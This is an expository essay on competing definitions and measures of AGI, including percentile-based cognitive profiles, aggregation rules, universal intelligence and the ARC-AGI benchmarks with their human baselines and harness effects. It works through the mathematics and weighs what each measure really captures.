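The percentiles refer to adults who already have the relevant skill. For English writing, that means people who are literate and fluent in English. The general levels are harder to reach than they look because this reference group changes with every task. Suppose a test covers 100 tasks, and a typical adult has the skill for only 20 of them. She could reach the Competent level on at most those 20. No ordinary person therefore has the breadth required for "Competent AGI", even though it requires only median performance at each task.

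Morris and colleagues require a system to reach a given level on "most cognitive tasks" but decline to say what share that is, so the cut-off is incomplete. They expect the share to be very high but probably below 100%, since people's abilities are also uneven and people still count as generally intelligent. They also did not build a benchmark, so the placements in the table are their own rough judgments. They rated the chatbots of 2023 Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics, and so Emerging overall.

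The scale is still useful for comparing definitions. Morris and colleagues place several older definitions of AGI at the Competent level but the one in OpenAI's Charter at the Exceptional level. Two people who disagree about whether AGI is near may just have different levels in mind.

### Ten domains and a score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a number to replace such judgments. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which psychologists developed over a century by giving people many different tests and analysing which scores rise and fall together. If people who do well on one vocabulary test also tend to do well on another, the two tests probably draw on a common ability. The theory has general intelligence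 at the top, a layer of broad abilities below it, and dozens of narrow ones, such as memory span, at the bottom.

The definition has ten domains, each worth 10 points out of 100.

| Domain | Example of a task or pass mark | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Top mark in US Advanced Placement exams | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 4 out of 6 on essay prompts from a graduate admissions test | 6 | 10 |
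| Mathematics | Over 95% on a set of arithmetic word problems | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 90th percentile on pattern puzzles | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Repeating a short list; answering questions about a long film | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil; not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Finding the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
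| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copying a passage within 60 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each domain divides into smaller tests with their own rules. Science is worth two points, and a system gets both if it is proficient in any two of physics, chemistry and biology, so it can get full marks without knowing any physics. Induction, the ability to discover a rule from examples, is tested with Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker has to find the pattern that completes a grid. A system gets no points below the 50th percentile of people, one point from the 50th up to the 90th, and two from the 90th upwards, so improving from the 50th percentile to the 89th doesn't raise its score. Each system takes the test twice, once with the puzzles in pictures and once in words, which makes induction worth four points in total.

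These pass marks also show how capable the "well-educated adult" is meant to be. A top mark in an Advanced Placement exam often corresponds to about the 80th percentile of the people who take it, and full marks in algebra require solving competition-level problems. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything tested, which is much more than having a degree. They published totals for two models but none for people, so a typical graduate's score is unknown.

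Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, which covers questions such as what the main conflict was in a film that the user showed the system last weekend. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the deficit to amnesia, because the model has to be told the context again in every interaction. Engineers can work around it by giving the model all the relevant documents at once or connecting it to a search tool. The researchers call such workarounds "capability contortions" and object to them for two reasons. First, very long inputs require a lot of computation and stop working when a task needs weeks of accumulated material. An examiner could check whether they stop working by running a test for several weeks. Second, the researchers argue that looking things up in a database is no substitute for integrated memory. This objection concerns the mechanism. If a system with a database answered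 every question about last weekend correctly, it would count as remembering under a purely functional criterion.

In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the definition still gave totals only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% and the zero for memory may not apply to newer systems. Anyone can grade those systems, because the definition is a set of task descriptions and not an automatic test, but Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders could reach different totals.

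### DeepMind's protocol

Google DeepMind returned to the subject in March 2026 with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which proposes ten cognitive faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

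Their protocol has three stages. Examiners first test a system on many tasks for each faculty, using unpublished questions so that the system cannot have seen the answers in training. An independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results. Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The proposed sample is demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to a US high-school degree. Recruiting such a sample is itself difficult. Finally, for each faculty, the examiners calculate the percentage of those people that the system outperforms. The ten percentages make up its profile.

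Burnell and colleagues illustrate the method with three hypothetical systems and do not profile any real ones. The first has serious weaknesses, the second is above the human median on every faculty, and the third is above the best person in the sample on every faculty. Many of the tests did not exist yet. When Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework in a blog post, also called *Measuring progress toward AGI*, they offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five of the ten faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

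### Whether a human list brings the species back

Burnell and colleagues intend their list of faculties to describe what a system can accomplish, not how it does so. But the faculties come from research on human minds. If human psychology determines what a machine has to be good at, the definition still seems to depend on the human species, which it was supposed to avoid.

A machine can score well on attention without having anything like human attention. People have to select what to look at because they can take in only so much at once. A machine that processed everything might never need to select, but it would still pass a test of finding the relevant item among distractions, because the test measures whether it finds the item.

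The human origin does affect which tasks count. CHC theory groups abilities by how people's scores vary, so abilities that every healthy adult has equally, or that no human has, don't show up in the data. Researchers also choose from what remains. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) distinguishes CHC theory, which was not devised to settle arguments about AI, from the later decisions about how to adapt and weight the tests. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one standard version of the theory lists 16 broad abilities, including smell and touch, and Hendrycks's team left out six physical or sensory ones. Smell is as human as arithmetic, but the team excluded it because they wanted to measure the mind and not its sensors, which has nothing to do with species.

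Such decisions can change the result. Three of the ten domains in the 2025 definition are kinds of memory, so memory accounts for 30% of the total. Burnell and colleagues use a single memory faculty and don't split it into short-term and long-term memory, because those mechanisms belong to the human brain and may not matter for AI. If the three memory domains were merged and the eight resulting domains weighted equally, GPT-5's total would rise from 57% to about 65% with the same answers.

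Burnell and colleagues call their list a starting point. They think it likely that some aspects of human cognition will not be relevant to AI, and that AI systems will have abilities people lack, such as perceiving distance with laser pulses, which some machines already do. The list also departs in a few places from their rule about ignoring how a system works. It includes the generation of internal thoughts, which they admit may be impossible to evaluate, and they write in the entry on reasoning that automatic pattern matching would not usually count. Two systems could give identical answers when only one of them used pattern matching, so a strictly functional test would have to drop that condition.

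A test of whether a machine can do what people can do has to take its list of abilities from people. Using that list to define intelligence in general would be a mistake, because a very able system with few human abilities would get a low score.

### Adding up an uneven profile

Researchers call a system jagged if it is far above people on some abilities and below them on others. GPT-5 had a jagged profile, with full marks in mathematics and none in long-term memory storage. Somebody has to combine the scores to give such a system a single verdict.

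Suppose a system is at the 95th percentile on nine faculties and the 20th on the tenth. Its mean percentile is (9 × 95 + 20) / 10 = 87.5, which is impressive, but its minimum is 20, so about four people in five outperform it on its weakest faculty. Under Levels of AGI, the rating would depend on what share of tasks counts as "most". Assuming the percentiles refer to skilled adults and each faculty counts as one task, the system would be an Expert AGI if "most" meant at least 90% of tasks, but only an Emerging AGI if it meant at least 95%.

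Hendrycks and colleagues add up their ten scores, which is equivalent to taking the mean. They warn that the total can mislead, since a system could score 90% with no long-term memory, and recommend reporting the whole profile. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, which supports using the lowest score more than the sum. But their threshold for AGI is 100%, which the mean can reach only if every domain does, so the mean and the lowest score always agree on whether a system meets it. The choice still affects how close to AGI a system appears, and it would also affect whether the system qualifies if a contract or forecast used a lower threshold, such as 90%.

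Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to letting strengths make up for weaknesses. He uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p, where s₁ to sₙ are the scores:

M_p = ((1/n) Σ s_i^p)^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the ordinary mean. Lowering p gives low scores more influence. At p = 0 the geometric mean replaces the formula, at p = −1 the result is the harmonic mean, and as p approaches −∞ the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati averages the results for p between −1 and 1. On this measure GPT-5 scores 24% instead of 58% (its total in an earlier version of the definition), and GPT-4 scores 7% instead of 27%.

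His main argument is that human abilities depend on one another. Limited working memory, for example, can hold back reasoning and learning. That is good evidence about people but weaker evidence about machines, because GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics while scoring zero on memory storage. He also points out that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, and that these results are closer to 24% than to 58%. This could be a coincidence, since the share of puzzles solved and the share of ability points earned are different quantities.

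A further problem is that a single zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other nine scores are. Fourati therefore replaces zeros with one millionth, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing them with 1% would give about 39%. A number that depends this much on the value substituted for zero is a poor basis for a threshold.

The right rule depends on its purpose. A company that wants one system to replace a whole employee has reason to look at the lowest score, because a single missing ability may ruin the work. A government watching for danger does not, because a system that is very bad at remembering films could still be excellent at designing pathogens. Hendrycks and colleagues note that an AI able to cause a pandemic could arrive before AGI. A profile also shows AI developers which abilities are missing. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, published in AI Frontiers, assesses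 whether closing the gap in each domain where the models lost points needs routine engineering or a breakthrough.

### Above the median on everything

A natural way to define "human-level" from a profile is to require a score above the human median on all ten faculties. Very few people would pass, even though the requirement sounds like a description of an average person.

Half of all people are above the median on any one ability. If the ten abilities were independent, the share above the median on all of them would be (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. But psychologists consistently find, as Fourati reports, that people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in others, so the actual share is higher.

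Suppose instead that the scores are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve, and so does any weighted sum of them) and that every pair has a correlation of 0.5. Such scores can be built from one number, G, shared by all of a person's abilities, and ten further numbers, E₁ to E₁₀, one for each ability. All eleven are independent draws from the same bell curve centred on zero. The person's score on ability i is (G + E_i)/√2, which is above the median of zero whenever E_i is greater than −G. She is therefore above the median on every ability exactly when −G is the smallest of the eleven numbers −G, E₁, …, E₁₀. Because the bell curve is symmetrical, −G has the same distribution as the others, so each of the eleven is equally likely to be the smallest, and the probability that she is above the median on every ability is 1 in 11.

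The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, but the rule would not describe most people at any correlation. Even if the ten abilities were perfectly correlated, only half of people would be above the median on all of them. The table shows how the pass rate changes with the cut-off.

| Rule for all ten faculties | People who pass if abilities are independent | People who pass if every correlation is 0.5 |
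|---|---|---|
| Above the 5th percentile | 60% | About 75% |
| Above the 50th percentile | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 11 |
| Above the 99th percentile | 1 in 10²⁰ | About 1 in 100,000 |

Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median on all ten faculties can match at least half of the human sample, which is true of each faculty separately but not of all ten together, because the half it matches differs from one faculty to the next. If scores on every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, a system exactly at the median on all ten would outperform one person in 11 on every faculty and be outperformed by one in 11 on every faculty. The other nine would each be better than the system at some faculties and worse at others.

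They also write that a system lagging behind humans in even one faculty could not match the generality of human intelligence. If "lagging" means scoring below the median, ten people in 11 could not match it either. However, a person with a below-average memory still has a functioning memory, while a machine may have none. That is a good reason to require a minimum in every faculty, but the minimum could be far below the median.

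So "human-level" understates the ability of a system that passes the all-above-median rule. Failing the rule does not show that a system is below human level, because most people fail too. A threshold meant for ordinary adults to meet could require at least the 5th percentile on every faculty, which about three quarters of people would pass under the same assumptions. A system at the 6th percentile on every faculty would also pass, so the rule might need to require a minimum average as well. The earlier system with nine faculties at the 95th percentile would meet both requirements.

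### When a test built for people measures something else

All these calculations depend on each score measuring the ability it is named after. Psychologists call this construct validity. They establish it for a human test by checking, for example, whether people with high scores also do well at other things that need the same ability. That evidence does not automatically apply to machines, so Morris and colleagues recommend checking whether psychological tests are suitable for machines before using them.

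For example, the 2025 definition asks how many times "r" appears in "raspberry" as part of a test of recognising letters and reading words. An adult who could not answer would probably struggle to read. But a language model receives text as tokens, which are chunks that often contain several letters. GPT-4 got no points for letters and full marks for writing, a combination that would be bizarre in a person, so its failure on letters was not evidence of illiteracy.

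A test can also be too easy to reveal a weakness. People find it hard to repeat a long string of digits, so short lists are enough to separate good memories from bad ones. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks on short lists of text, so the test could not distinguish them. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues describe GPT-4's working memory as imprecise and say that GPT-5's improvement with long texts appears in the reading score instead.

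Speed raises a different difficulty because a person's reaction time depends on their nervous system, while a chatbot's depends partly on the computer and the network connection. Burnell and colleagues therefore recommend measuring speed but leave it off their list of faculties. The 2025 definition gives speed the same weight as reasoning, so new hardware could raise a model's AGI score with no change to the model.

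Among people, performance on the puzzles known as Raven's matrices strongly predicts performance on other cognitive tests. Hendrycks and colleagues say that this may not hold for AI, so they treat the puzzles only as a direct measure of abstract reasoning and give no domain extra weight. The scores would not measure even that if a model had memorised the puzzles, so they keep two sets private.

Examiners can check construct validity for machines much as they do for people. They can reword the questions or change the format. If the score then drops sharply, the test was measuring something narrower than its name suggests. They can also check whether the score predicts success at other tasks. This second check needs care because larger models tend to be better at almost everything, so two scores may rise together across models without depending on a common ability.

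The link between these cognitive profiles and real work is still largely untested. Burnell and colleagues expect, on theoretical grounds, that each faculty matters in practice, but say that researchers still need to demonstrate it. Hendrycks and colleagues do not offer their total score as a direct predictor of automation. GPT-5 scored 57% on their profile, higher than on GDPval and far higher than on the Remote Labor Index, but results from one model cannot establish how the three measures are related. Researchers would need profiles and work samples from many systems, including some with similar totals but different weaknesses.

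## Measures of general ability that need no human comparison

The cognitive profiles in the previous section took their abilities from psychology and many of their pass marks from people's scores. Some researchers have tried to define general ability without using people for either. They describe the possible tasks mathematically and score any agent, whether a person, an animal or a program, on how well it does across them. Such a scale could be defined without testing any humans.

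### Universal intelligence

The best-known attempt is *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. In words, they define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions. An environment is anything that answers each action with an observation and a numerical reward, so a maze with food in it is an environment, and so is a game of chess that pays 1 for a win. Their formula is:

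Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence. E contains every environment that a computer program could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, which is therefore between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ on a chosen reference machine, meaning a computer with a fixed programming language.

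The term 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, and each extra bit of program length halves it. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about one thousandth, and one with a 20-bit program about one millionth. Some weighting is necessary because E is infinite and an unweighted sum could be infinite too. Legg and Hutter justify giving simpler environments more weight by citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence.

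Suppose, with invented figures, that E contains only three environments, each with two buttons. In each round, one button gives a reward, and an agent that always presses the rewarded button earns a total of 1. One agent always presses left, while another learns the pattern but misses a fifth of the reward as it learns.

| Environment | Which button pays | K | Weight | Reward for always pressing left | Reward for the learner |
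|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always left | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 |
| B | Left and right in turn | 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| C | Left once, then right three times, repeating | 5 | 0.03125 | 0.25 | 0.8 |

The agent that always presses left scores (0.5 × 1) + (0.125 × 0.5) + (0.03125 × 0.25) = 0.570. The learner scores 0.8 × 0.65625 = 0.525. The first agent scores higher because pressing left works best in the environment with the greatest weight. The full set E would also include an environment where only the right button gives a reward, and there this agent would score zero. Whether that is enough to put the learner ahead depends on how short that environment's program is.

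### Why nobody can read off the score

No program can calculate K for every environment. If one could, a programmer could use it to write a program of less than a million bits that searches for the first environment with a complexity above a million bits and then simulates it. This is a contradiction, because a complexity above a million bits means that no program under a million bits can simulate that environment.

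Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the universal intelligence measure as "only asymptotically computable", which makes it hard to build a practical test from it. They instead estimate it by drawing random programs in a very simple programming language, treating each as an environment and averaging an agent's rewards over the sample. They used this estimate to compare learning algorithms. Since the measure can be estimated in this way, the inability to calculate its exact value is not a decisive objection.

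The choice of reference machine is a worse problem. A program's length depends on the language it is written in. A language with a short command for alternating buttons might give environment B a complexity of 1 and environment A a complexity of 3. With those weights, the agent that always presses left scores 0.383 and the learner still scores 0.525, so their ranking reverses although neither agent has changed.

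A standard theorem shows that changing the reference machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates one machine's language into the other's. This bound is too loose to solve the problem. If the translator takes 100 bits, the weight of an environment can still change by a factor of up to 2^100, or about 10^30.

Hutter's AIXI is a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, defined to get the highest possible score on a given reference machine. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter proved that an AIXI built for one machine can score close to the minimum on another. They also proved that for any policy a computer can follow, even a very simple one, there is a reference machine on which it scores close to the maximum.

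Defenders can reply that these machines are contrived and that nobody would choose one in practice. This reply is reasonable for a rough comparison of learning algorithms. It helps much less with a capability threshold, because there is no agreed test of which machines are natural enough to use, and a small difference in score may decide whether a contract's terms apply.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to performance across many environments but rejects using Occam's razor to weight them. The objection has force because an environment with a short program may be neither common nor important. Simulating a hospital or a family would take a very long program, so such environments contribute almost nothing to the sum, although they matter more to most people than a simple two-button game.

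### A test that can stop at any time

In *Measuring Universal Intelligence* (2010), José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe tried to turn the idea into a test that people could run. They replaced Kolmogorov complexity with a quantity that also counts running time. In the computer scientist Leonid Levin's version, a program's score is its length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps it takes, so a 10-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps scores 20. An examiner can compute this quantity, unlike Kolmogorov complexity, because the search can exclude programs that run for too long.

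They also restricted the environments to those where an agent's actions keep affecting the outcome, which excludes any where one early mistake decides the rest, and where rewards balance so that an agent acting at random averages zero. The difficulty adapts to the agent, as in an oral exam where the questions get harder after correct answers. They called it an "anytime" test because an examiner can stop it at any moment and still have an estimate, which improves the longer the test runs. They intended it for people, animals and machines of any speed.

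Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, tested a simplified version in *Comparing Humans and AI Agents* (2011). Twenty people and a program did the same seven exercises. Each took place in a set of connected cells, with three in the easiest exercise and nine in the hardest. Two objects moved around the cells in a repeating pattern, one leaving rewards and the other penalties, and the agent had to work out where to go. The program used Q-learning, a standard method from the 1980s that keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation and updates it after every move.

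The people and the program had similar average scores, probably because the exercises were too few and too simple to call on most of what people can do. The program was a lookup table and clearly lacked the general intelligence of the people, who could also hold a conversation, cook and learn a new card game from a friend. The exercises may also have suited the program, which received each situation in a form it could store directly, while people had to make sense of symbols on a screen.

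The experiment did not refute the theory behind the test, because the seven exercises were a tiny sample of the possible environments. But the researchers could recognise the result as a problem only because they already knew that people are more able than Q-learning. Their definition left out humans, yet they still needed a human comparison to check whether the test measured general ability.

### Learning efficiently from what people already know

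In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce skill with enough training data or build it in by hand. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the new tasks differ from what it has already encountered.

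Leaving out the averaging over tasks and ways of learning them, his formula has roughly this shape:

intelligence ≈ generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system knows about the task before it starts, and experience is what it takes in while learning. Suppose two programs reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 50 games and the other after five million. They are equally skilled, but the first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition, unless its programmers gave it a winning strategy at the start. Chollet defined these quantities using measures related to Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate his formula exactly.

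Unlike Legg and Hutter, Chollet deliberately kept people as a reference point. He argued that no system learns from nothing and that general ability always covers a limited range of tasks. People are born with, or develop very early, some understanding of objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry, which psychologists call core knowledge. Because nobody can remove this knowledge from a person before a test, the fair alternative is to let machines have it too and set tasks that require no other prior knowledge.

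This makes comparisons between people and machines more meaningful but less neutral between species. A creature that learned quickly but had no concept of a solid object would do badly on Chollet's tasks, and its score would not measure how well it learned anything else.

### Puzzles that people find easy

Chollet's own test, now called ARC-AGI-1, came out with the 2019 paper. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, where some rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds per task. (Chollet co-founded the foundation, which now runs the tests and is usually called ARC Prize.)

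The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Scores in the 2024 competition reached 53.5%, using programs that kept training while they worked on each task. ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. Its tasks have the same format but require several steps of reasoning, and each takes people about 300 seconds on average.

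ARC-AGI-2, the harder version of the benchmark, reopened the gap between AI and people. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, reports that people averaged 60% and that at least two people had solved each task within two attempts. The test therefore had a human baseline of 60%, even though humans could solve 100% of its tasks. By December 2025, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified, Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

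It is hard to tell how much of this improvement is intelligence in Chollet's sense, because his definition also depends on how much relevant experience a system had. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's own code for matching numbers to colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. This is good evidence that the training data contained ARC puzzles. It does not show that the model had seen the private tasks, but ARC Prize points out that a developer could generate millions of similar puzzles and train on those.

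### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with 135 small turn-based games that the foundation calls environments. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. To reduce the advantage of prior knowledge, the designers excluded letters, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go", and tried to make every game different from existing ones.

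The foundation recruited players from the general public at a test centre in San Francisco. They received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. Each player saw each game only once. Altogether, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. About ten people tried each game, and the designers kept only those that at least two people completed.

This selection rule explains the claim that humans can solve 100% of the games. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. Its table adds up to 145 completions in 342 attempts, or about 42%, so an ordinary person would fail more often than not. All ten players finished one game, while only two of 12 finished another.

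The rule also makes the test unsuitable as a neutral ranking of people and machines. A game that every human player failed could not enter the benchmark, even if a program could have solved it easily. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) states that all versions should be "easy for humans, hard for AI". This is a sensible way to find out what machines still lack, but a low machine score partly reflects how the designers chose the tasks.

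If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and an AI system takes *a* actions, the system's score for that level is (*h*/*a*)². A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the weights rise from 1/15 for the first level to 5/15 for the fifth.

Suppose a system matches the baseline on levels 1 and 2, takes twice as many actions on levels 3 and 4, and never completes level 5. Its score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) / 15, or about 32%. The system has completed four of the five levels, but a reader who saw only the score might think it had failed most of the game.

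A system can earn up to 115% on a single level by beating the baseline, though no game can contribute more than 100%. (The printed formula caps the ratio before squaring it, which would allow 132%, but ARC Prize's descriptions give 115%.) The bonus lets a very efficient performance on one level make up for a slightly inefficient one on another.

The human baseline has already changed once. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the baseline at launch was the second-best of the ten first-time players. ARC Prize then switched to the median player on each level, because a lucky early choice could give one person an unusually low count. The change made human level slightly easier to reach without any improvement in AI.

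Even the median baseline exceeds the typical visitor's performance, because it includes only people who completed the level. In the game that two of 12 players finished, the baseline for the last level comes from those two. A score of 100% therefore means doing about as well as the typical successful player on every level of every game, and few of the people tested could have done that.

### One model, two scores

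The best AI systems scored 0.5% or less at launch. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% in September, depending on the harness, which is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to act.

In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model retains between moves only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features from the model's developer, which for Astra preserve its hidden reasoning between moves and compress the history when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the scores at six levels of reasoning effort.

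| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Retaining reasoning mattered far more than increasing effort. With effort set to none, Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises news reports, including TNW's own, that compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the standard setup. With retained reasoning and compression, Sol scored 38.3% in OpenAI's own test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

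ARC Prize had good reason to distrust harnesses. Researchers at Duke University built one using a few public games, and it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the model still scored 0% on another. The researchers had supplied a strategy that suited only some games. Chollet now excludes harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer, if the tester reports them along with the cost.

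Astra's 62.7% on the Standard harness is the better score for comparing it with other models, because that harness gives every company's model the same interface. The Provider Adapter score is arguably fairer for comparing Astra with people, because human players do not forget their reasoning after every move. The comparison is still imperfect, since people played without a notepad and could not preserve a long train of thought word for word.

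Astra, run in the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead in action efficiency even after machines learned to finish the games. Astra's result is strong evidence against that expectation, at least for games of this type.

"Efficiency" here refers only to actions. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that the score ignores internal computation, so a system that considers thousands of possible moves is scored only on the one it makes. Astra's run at maximum effort cost $17,332. If that covered each of the 55 games in the test set once, it came to about $315 per game, compared with roughly $13 per attempt for a human player before bonuses. ARC Prize also estimates that a player's brain uses less than a tenth of a cent's worth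 of energy per game. Astra is therefore more efficient than people in moves but less efficient in money and energy.

The score also leaves out what the system learned before the test, which was central to Chollet's definition. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the game format became public, made much smaller gains on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. On one game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way, it did worse than the model before it. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though his test cannot show what Anthropic trained the model on. The same question applies to Astra. The score also ignores people's years of experience with screens and games, so it is hard to know which side the omission favours.

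ARC Prize says Astra reached human parity by the benchmark's own measure but, unlike some others, does not claim that Astra is AGI. It defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and clear endings, which many human skills lack.

### Marking human level on a scale without humans

An examiner could calculate a version of the ARC-AGI-3 score without using human results. For each game, the foundation also estimates the fewest actions that a player who already knows the rules would need. The examiner could divide that number by the number of actions a system takes. If the shortest solution to a level has 20 actions and a system takes 40, it scores 50%.

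A contract could use this score to define a capability threshold, such as at least 50% on nine levels out of ten. That threshold would be usable, but to justify calling it "human-level", somebody would have to test people on the same levels. If the median person took 50 actions on the level above, human level would be 40%. Similarly, physicists can define the Celsius scale without mentioning bodies, but doctors had to measure people to learn that a healthy body is at about 37 degrees.

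Starting with a scale that does not depend on people still has advantages. Once researchers have marked human level at a score such as 40%, that number can stay fixed, whereas the score at a given percentile changes whenever the population does. Readers can also see how far a system is above or below the mark, while a score capped at the human baseline hides how far above it a system is. Scales based on task difficulty, with human results marked on them, use the same approach. The universal intelligence measure could too, in principle, if everyone agreed on a reference machine and had a good enough approximation.

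Testing people can set the threshold for human-level performance, but it does not show that the test measures general ability. In the 2011 experiment, a threshold set at the average human score would have rated a simple Q-learning program as about human-level.

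## Difficulty scales marked with human reference points

A test can score a system by the difficulty of the tasks it completes and use people's results only to interpret the scores. Several research groups now measure AI in roughly this way. Their scales differ in how they define difficulty, how they use people's results, and how reliably a system must succeed before it gets credit for a level.

### Position in a group, or position on a scale

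Psychologists call a score norm-referenced if it gives someone's position within a group of test-takers, as a percentile does. A criterion-referenced score gives the difficulty of what someone can do, regardless of who else can do it.

Suppose a woman with a temperature of 39°C sits in a waiting room with 20 other patients. On an ordinary day she may be hotter than 19 of them, but during a flu epidemic she may be hotter than only eight. Her rank drops sharply even though her temperature is the same. A doctor who knows the temperature of a healthy body can interpret her reading without measuring the other patients.

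Percentile profiles such as DeepMind's are norm-referenced, so they depend on the people in the sample. Scoring AI systems against one another is even less stable, because companies replace the systems every few months. In a 2026 note, the ADeLe Team make this complaint about the Epoch Capabilities Index, which places models on one scale by jointly analysing their results on many benchmarks. Adding new models or benchmarks to the analysis can shift the scale.

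### ADeLe's 18 scales

The team's own method, ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), is criterion-referenced. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced it in a 2025 preprint, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, and *Nature* published a later version in 2026. ADeLe rates every test question on 18 scales. Eleven concern abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, and five concern knowledge, from the natural sciences to everyday customs. The other two rate how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to finish it (which the researchers call Volume), both of which can make any question harder.

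Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5+. A written rubric describes every level and gives three example questions. In one well-known puzzle, Sally leaves her marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Working out that Sally will look in the basket may be level 4 on the scale for understanding minds but level 0 on the scale for reasoning about quantities.

Zhou and colleagues collected 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and had GPT-4o apply the rubrics, because paying people to rate them all would have cost too much. As a check, five people rated a sample and resolved their disagreements. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with the agreed ratings at 0.75 to 0.94, depending on the scale. This shows that people and the model apply the rubrics similarly, though both sets of ratings could reflect the same mistake about what makes a question hard.

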